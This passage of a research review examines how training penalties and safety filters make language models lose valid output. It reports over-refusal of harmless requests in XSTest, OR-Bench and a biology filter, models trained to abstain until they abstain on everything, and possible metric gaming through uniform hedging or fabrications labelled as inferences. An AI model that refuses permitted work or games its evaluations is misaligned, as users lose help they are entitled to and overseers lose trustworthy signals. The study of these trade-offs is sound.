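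Some headline scores already give credit for abstaining. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index weights Omniscience accuracy at 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) at 5%. How confident a model must be for answering to raise its expected score depends on how often it is already right and how often it abstains. A model that gets half the questions right and abstains on half of the rest must be more than about 67% sure before answering another question. With the same accuracy but fewer abstentions, the threshold is higher.

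### Training with three outcomes

Developers can also assign different rewards to the three outcomes during training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on questions that came with retrieved documents. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and an error −1, and they varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence exceeds (1 + a)/2. The table gives results on CRAG, the benchmark that also supplied the training questions.

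| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by less than four points. Raising it again to 0.5 lowered the share of correct answers by six points and the error rate by less than four. In this case, a mild penalty mostly removed bad guesses, but strengthening it removed more and more good answers.

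The results were less favourable without retrieved documents. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Llama's average accuracy across four benchmarks was 31.0%, compared with 32.1% before training and 36.7% when abstentions counted as errors. The accuracy of a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, although its error rate fell much further, from 61.4% to 12.9%.

The same three-way reward caused larger losses in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without retrieved documents. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

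| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The reason lies partly in the training algorithm, which compares several responses to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions. The abstentions always score above average in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned to answer correctly. In one run it eventually abstained on every question. All its responses then had the same score, so learning stopped. The expected-score calculation does not account for this problem because it treats the model's chance of being right as fixed.

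KARL changes the reward according to whether any answer in the group is correct. If at least one is, the model gets 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error or an abstention. If none is, it gets 1 for abstaining. An initial stage, on half of the questions, rewards only correct answers so that the model first learns to recall more facts.

This recovered about eight points of correct answers compared with the three-way reward, but added about five points of errors. The more cautious model is still better if an error does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. KARL's rule also doesn't account for how often the model is right. If even one answer in a group is correct by luck, the rule penalises abstaining as heavily as an error, which encourages guessing on questions the model usually gets wrong.

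### Abstention spreading to reasoning

Training a model to abstain on factual questions can also make it less accurate on reasoning problems. Gao, Huang and colleagues found that training the Llama model with the three-way reward lowered its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 64.3% to 53.4% and raised its abstention rate from 2.1% to 28.1%. With KARL, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

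Wei and colleagues found a far more severe case with R-Tuning, an older method that does not use reinforcement learning. They had the model attempt each training question 256 times and trained it to answer "I don't know" to the questions it never got right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting model abstained 91.3% of the time and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The original model could solve most of these problems, so the training had suppressed a great deal of valid reasoning.

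The three-way reward caused no such loss on GSM8K in either study, so the damage depends on the method and the task. These results are evidence that abstention can spread from recall to inference, but they don't involve false flags. Training the models to be cautious about facts also made them cautious on problems that required deduction.

### Hedged answers

Yona and colleagues propose a third option, giving the uncertain answer with a hedge that matches the model's confidence. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers. Abstaining avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. With suitable hedges, the user gets all 100 answers and a warning to check them. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently.

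The wording of an answer fits when its decisiveness matches the model's internal confidence. Internal confidence is the share of repeated attempts that don't contradict the answer, and decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the answer after reading it. If six of ten attempts don't contradict "1961" but the model states the year without hedging, the gap between the two is about 0.4. If it writes "probably 1961" and readers take that to mean 65%, the gap is 0.05.

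Current models are poor at matching their wording to their confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to confidence and 1 means a perfect match. They cite promising results from special prompts, fine-tuning and changes to a model's internal state, as well as evidence that reasoning models express their confidence better. Matching wording to the model's own consistency should be easier than knowing perfectly which answers are true. But a model that does this will still state a wrong answer confidently if it gives that answer every time.

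Redefining hallucination as confident error also lets models exploit the metric in a new way. A model that hedged every answer would never make a confident error, but its hedges would give users no information. Yona and colleagues recognise this risk, as well as the risk that a model may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure.

A metric can discourage uniform hedging by scoring the stated probabilities. The Brier score, a standard method, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose a model answers two equal sets of questions and gets 90% right in the first and 30% right in the second. Assigning 60% to every answer would be calibrated overall but score 0.24, while assigning 90% to the first set and 30% to the second would score 0.15.

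Hedging also relies on readers to act on the warning. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard such warnings, and that withholding low-confidence answers may be better in many applications. Their earlier paper mentions the option of giving a less specific answer. A model that is unsure of a birthday but confident of the season could answer "sometime in autumn".

### Whether hedges can mark inferences

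A hedge shows how sure the model is of a claim, but not whether the claim was stated or inferred, and confidence is often a poor guide to that. In the stomach patient's note, the warning against amoxicillin is an inference that follows almost certainly from the reported penicillin allergy. The patient directly reported smoking for "about fifteen years", but he may have misremembered. A model that hedged according to confidence alone might therefore hedge the smoking history but not the warning.

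Measuring confidence by repetition is also a problem for inferences. A model might write "peptic ulcer disease" in every version of the note because the symptoms and treatment suggest it, even though the test results are still pending. Its internal confidence, measured this way, would be close to 1, so the unhedged diagnosis would count as faithfully worded.

Marking inferences would therefore need a second label for the basis of a claim, for example "suspected ulcer, inferred from the symptoms and treatment; not stated by the doctor". Yona and colleagues make a related call for models to identify whether they are uncertain because a question is ambiguous or because they lack the knowledge. But their proposal covers short factual questions with clear answers, not long texts, so it does not test whether models can label inferences reliably.

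Such a label would let a clinician check the reasoning instead of searching the transcript for words that nobody said. During training, the label would protect the inference only if the judge accepted labelled claims. The judge would also have to check that the evidence supports the inference, or a model could avoid penalties by labelling its fabrications as inferences.

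## Penalties on harmful, toxic and repetitive output

Developers also penalise harmful answers, toxic language and repetition. A crude detector could confuse each of these with something harmless, such as a question about killing a computer program, a gay man's tweet about his own life, or a doctor's follow-up question about a pain the patient has already mentioned. There is little direct evidence that hallucination penalties remove valid inferences, but this becomes more plausible if these other penalties also remove harmless text.

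### Refusing harmless questions

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make them refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. The questions are of ten types, with 25 of each. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some use violent figures of speech, and others are about video games.

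They then made 200 unsafe counterparts by changing the questions as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill". Without the unsafe questions, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. A similar test for medical notes could use the same advice, to avoid amoxicillin, for one patient with a penicillin allergy and another with no allergies.

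Röttger and colleagues read every response themselves. A partial refusal both refuses and answers, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time. A system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
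| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Adding a safety prompt to Mistral reduced its unsafe answers but raised full and partial refusals of safe questions from 1.6% to 18.8%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning excessive sensitivity to certain words. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 usually recognised that a safe question was about something like a video game and refused anyway.

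XSTest soon became too easy. By 2024, Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of its safe questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of harder ones:

1. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories.
2. It rewrote each one as five harmless requests that a cautious model might still refuse. A request about killing someone could become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play.
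3. Three other models voted on whether each new request was safe, and the researchers kept those that a majority accepted.

This produced 80,000 requests. A harder subset contains about 1,000 of them that several leading models had refused. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten requests were still harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. The share could be higher in the harder subset, since models are more likely to refuse harmful requests.

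Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set, though newer models generally refused less. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful output across 21 open-weight models. The table shows some of their OR-Bench results.

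| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that produced unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The difference may come partly from what each study counted. Cui and colleagues compared two refusal rates, both of which rise if a model becomes more likely to refuse any request. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, so a model could do well by giving a safe answer to a harmful request. Qwen produced less unsafe content than Llama and also over-refused less, so a low rate of unsafe content doesn't require frequent over-refusal. However, their two LLM judges often disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

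### Filters and training methods since 2025

Some of the most severe over-refusal in 2026 came from a separate filter. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, a classifier sent nearly all biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately included a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless.

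The losses were concentrated in a few subjects and looked small in the overall figures. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the other model. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

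In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic was therefore willing to let Fable answer most of the requests that the old classifier had been diverting. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and dangerous uses), but the announcement gives no figures for how many it missed.

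Anthropic reported that Fable itself very rarely refused harmless requests in other areas, namely the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The trade-off was clearer for Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity coding tasks. Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Safety training can cause over-refusal even if every label in the training data is correct. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that harmful requests also contain harmless wording, and a model can learn to refuse in response to either. If every training request that begins "How do I kill" is refused, the model may learn to refuse any request with that opening. They propose accounting for such triggers during safety training.

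OpenAI's older safety training taught models to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this works badly for dual-use requests, which a model can often answer safely in general terms. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, and who could be planning a display or building a bomb. In its newer training, OpenAI assesses whether the answer is safe and, if it is, rewards helpfulness.

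OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and substantially more helpful than o3, which was trained the older way. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI says controlled experiments showed the same pattern. Some recent methods still trade safety against helpfulness. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two methods for models that reason before answering. SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones, while R2D was good at refusing harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones.

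### Toxic language and dialect

Detoxification steers a model away from insults, threats and slurs. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2:

- DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model.
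- Filtering generates ten outputs and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on non-toxic tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, but 4.3-fold on non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Xu and colleagues also compared tweets in White-Aligned English with equivalents in African-American English. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African-American English versions. As they increased the strength of GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. Crowdworkers rated the detoxified models' writing lower when the prompt was in African-American English.

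For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text. They then removed documents that the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, had scored above a threshold, and trained new versions on the rest. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. They also tried PPLM and a filter on the model's outputs.

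Human raters did find the models less toxic. But after strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were false positives. In the model trained with the strictest threshold, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Similarly, after Wang and Lai filtered out most of a captioning model's real hallucinations, nearly all the remaining flags were false.

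The strictest filtering made the model worse at predicting text in general, even text with very low toxicity scores. Its predictions worsened more for text about female actors than about male actors, for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than in White-Aligned English.

Both studies trace these losses to the classifiers. Xu and colleagues explain that people who label training data without knowing African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so a classifier can learn to associate the names of these groups with toxicity.

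Neither study repeated the detoxification with an unbiased classifier, so this explanation is strongly supported but not proved. African-American English made up only 0.07% of the web documents Welbl and colleagues used, and any filtering might worsen predictions more for rare kinds of text. But the original model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about any other ethnic group tested, and its predictions of this text worsened the most after detoxification. Welbl and colleagues think that less biased classifiers could avoid the trade-off.

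A similar pattern appears in newer models. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts on the benchmark. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

### Repeated questions in a medical consultation

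Baichuan-M3, the medical model whose factuality reward penalises unsupported claims, was also trained to interview simulated patients. Its main reward came from a checklist for the whole consultation, and training on this alone made the model ask more redundant questions. Baichuan's researchers tried penalising repetition across the whole dialogue. They report that repetition fell, but that the logic score, GPT-5's rating of how coherently the consultation proceeded, also fell sharply.

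They then developed a method called SPAR, which assigns blame to individual exchanges. Each exchange consists of one message from the patient and one from the model. A checker gives it a factor of 1 if it has no faults and a lower factor if it has one, such as about 0.1 for repetition or 0.9 for stiff phrasing. If it has several faults, only the lowest factor counts. The training signal for each exchange, called its advantage, is:

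advantage = (factor × score of the whole dialogue − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The average and standard deviation come from several dialogues about the same case, before any penalties are applied. A positive advantage for an exchange makes the model more likely to repeat what it did there, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the dialogues average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. One dialogue scores 0.7 and has ten exchanges, one of which repeats an earlier question. For simplicity, the average and standard deviation stay the same in every row.

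| Training signal | Nine useful exchanges | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +1 | +1 |
| 0.2 off the whole dialogue | −1 | −1 |
| Factor of 0.1 on the repeated exchange | +1 | −5.3 |

The penalty on the whole dialogue discourages nine useful exchanges along with the bad one, whereas SPAR discourages only the repetition. Leaving penalties out of the average also keeps them from cancelling out. If they were included and every dialogue lost 0.2 for one repetition, the average would fall by 0.2 too.

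The size of the penalty also affects when the model learns to correct a fault. In a dialogue with an average score of 0.6, stiff phrasing has an advantage of only −0.3 when the standard deviation is 0.2. If the standard deviation falls to 0.03 as training makes the dialogues more alike, the advantage becomes −2. A severe fault such as repetition produces a strong signal from the start.

SPAR reduced repetition and kept the consultations coherent. This supports the researchers' view that spreading penalties too widely damaged the model's reasoning. But SPAR also penalised other faults, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Precise penalties also help only if the checker is right. A doctor may sensibly ask about allergies again before prescribing, and if the checker marked that question as redundant, SPAR would discourage it very strongly.

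### How close the parallels are

| Penalised behaviour | Valid output lost | Cause of the loss | How developers applied pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Answers to harmless questions | Models learn to refuse harmless wording | Safety training and system prompts |
| Dangerous help with biology | Fable's answers to ordinary biology questions | The classifier has a deliberate safety margin | A separate filter, without retraining Fable |
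| Toxic language | Quality of text by or about minorities | Classifiers flag harmless dialect and identity words | Filtering, steering and further training |
| Repeated questions | Coherent questioning | The penalty covers the whole dialogue | Reinforcement learning |

Detoxification is the closest parallel to the false flagging of valid inferences. In both cases, a faulty detector marks valid text as bad, developers optimise the model to avoid such text, and the model gets worse at producing it. Xu and colleagues also found that stronger detoxification increased the disparity between dialects. But a literal hallucination judge flags inferences because of its instructions, while a toxicity classifier flags dialect because of biased data. The judge may therefore be easier to correct, although a more lenient one could miss fabrications.

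Over-refusal from safety training is a looser parallel, since the model may refuse harmless questions that no judge flagged. It more closely resembles how training a model to abstain on factual questions can make it abstain on mathematics problems too. A safety score that counts only harmful answers also has a form of omission blindness, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

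The repetition case shows that a penalty covering too much of the output can suppress good content, even when the detector is right and omission blindness plays no part. For hallucinations, this is an argument for penalising individual claims instead of whole answers. But if the judge is literal, more precise penalties would teach the model to drop valid inferences more efficiently.

### When losing valid output is worth it

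A developer may reasonably accept many false alarms if a missed error would be far worse. Suppose answering a harmful request does harm H, blocking a harmless one costs B, and a request has probability q of being harmful. Blocking it is better when qH > (1 − q)B, which means:

q > B/(B + H)

If H is three times B, the developer should block requests that are more than 25% likely to be harmful. If H is 10,000 times B, the threshold is about one in 10,000, so blocking can be right even when almost every blocked request is harmless.

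Anthropic makes this argument for Fable's biology filter. It judged that Fable could help someone develop a biological weapon in ways they could not find elsewhere, and that such misuse could be catastrophic. Sending blocked requests to another model also made false alarms less harmful, because users still received an answer. A more precise filter would have been better, but Anthropic says waiting for one would have delayed Fable by weeks or months.

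The argument is weaker when false alarms have serious consequences. Blocking useful medical research could do serious harm, and Anthropic sees biology and medicine as the area where AI could do the most good. False alarms also drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Even so, Anthropic again chose a wide margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, citing the model's greater abilities.

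Whether users can see that they have lost something also matters. Interconnects notes that users are notified when Fable's biology and cybersecurity filters intervene. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises a separate safeguard on AI development that affected only 0.03% of queries. It argues that users who worry about hidden interference may suspect it whenever an answer looks strange, which could do more damage than the interventions. A missing inference in a medical note is even harder to notice, because no warning or second model's answer appears in its place.

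In medical notes, how strictly to penalise unsupported claims depends on the claim. A strict rule makes sense for referrals, because inventing one is dangerous and omitting an optional suggestion usually does little harm. But leaving out a warning about penicillin could be as dangerous as inventing a treatment. If the two errors are equally harmful, a claim should be included when it is more than 50% likely to be correct, and a judge that rejects the warning merely because nobody said it is far too strict.
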